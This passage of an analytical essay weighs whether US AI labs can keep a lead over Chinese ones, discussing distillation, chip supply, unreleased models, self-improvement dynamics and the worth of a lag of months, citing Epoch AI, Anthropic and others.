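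Followers gain more from *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, but the gains vary by skill. In Epoch AI's data, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 84% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 34% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation might reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but not tenfold.

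Anthropic says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude this way, while 4 billion were enough to distil R1. In ChinAI, Ding replies that Anthropic is a poor accuser because it recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books, and that broad rules against distillation could harm American developers. Premise 4 depends on how much distillation helps Chinese models, and neither point is evidence of that.

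Followers can also learn from their users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that cheap, open Chinese models attract developers, whose changes improve the models and attract more developers. Alibaba's Qwen family has over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On this account, wide adoption is a cause of better AI as well as a result, much as Reed argues about learning from use.

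### Chips and secrecy

Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips will eventually leave China further behind. It cites an estimate, based on the two companies' roadmaps, that Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but it does not name the analyst. Total processing performance adds up how fast all the chips can calculate. It leaves out their memory and the connections between them, which affect how well they can train one large model together. Either company could also miss the targets in its roadmap.

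The Huawei figure also compares two companies rather than two countries. It excludes other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Most importantly, it excludes the American chips that Chinese laboratories already use. Anthropic itself cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in South-East Asia, and a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China. It also cites a study, again unnamed, estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. That comparison is more useful, but it depends on a policy Anthropic is asking for.

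Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap in computing power has not changed much, which would explain why the gap in capability has not changed much either. It doubts that China can narrow the gap in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production, but is less sure about later years. Ding's warning that export controls could speed up China's chip industry matters most then. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said the gap in AI may be widening.

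Secrecy could widen the real gap without changing the published one. Epoch AI can score only models with results on enough public tests, and American companies do not always release their best models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did, so an outsider measuring the gap in March would have missed that model.

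### Whether self-improvement would preserve a lead

Anthropic expects a lead in chips to compound as AI does more of the research, and Epoch AI agrees that the gap in capability could then widen even if the ratio of chips stays the same. Parker Whitfill, who studied computing bottlenecks with Wu, doubts that self-improvement would secure the current leader's position. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, used GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then sold access to GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

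The leader could respond by keeping its best model for internal use and selling a weaker one, or by limiting how much each customer can use. Its rivals would then work with older tools. If AI software doubled in quality every month, a six-week delay would leave them with tools about a third as good as the leader's. But a company that holds back its best model also gives up revenue that could pay for chips, and it risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

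Anthropic's scenarios partly support Whitfill. In the more pessimistic one, Chinese laboratories approach parity in part because they keep using American models for their own AI research. So Anthropic and Whitfill differ mainly over whether a leader could and would cut its rivals off. Whitfill's argument also applies more strongly to a company's lead than to a country's, because the fast follower might be another American laboratory.

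A follower that stole the leader's best model would no longer depend on the leader for access, but it would still need chips. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many automated researchers. In the simple feedback model, where AI does all the research, it would need ten months to make an improvement that took the leader one month. It would have to keep stealing new models to stay level, unless progress was already near its limit.

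### What a lead of months is worth

If power comes mainly through adoption, a lag of four to eight months hardly matters. That lag is 3% to 7% of a ten-year transition, and a country that trained engineers faster could easily make it up. The follower's model may also be good enough for most work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Such models can also be very cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

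The same lag would matter much more if AI improved itself quickly. If software quality doubled every four months, a lag of four to eight months would mean the leader's AI was two to four times as good as the follower's. If it doubled every four weeks, the leader's AI would be about 20 times as good with a four-month lag and over 400 times as good with an eight-month lag. In the earlier worked example, a threefold advantage in adoption would then offset a lead of less than two months. The lags measured so far therefore can't refute the race argument, because progress was much slower when they were measured.

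The lag figures count against the idea that the leader is already pulling away. American companies have had more chips and better models throughout, yet the lag has stayed within about a year. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is too recent and depends too much on unreleased models to appear in these figures. A growing forward-looking lag would be better evidence for the race argument, especially if it grew while Chinese laboratories were gaining chips and still had access to American models.

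A model that lags behind the leader can still be dangerous in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A better model might have found the flaws sooner, but a model six or seven months behind could still exploit them before anyone had installed the fixes.
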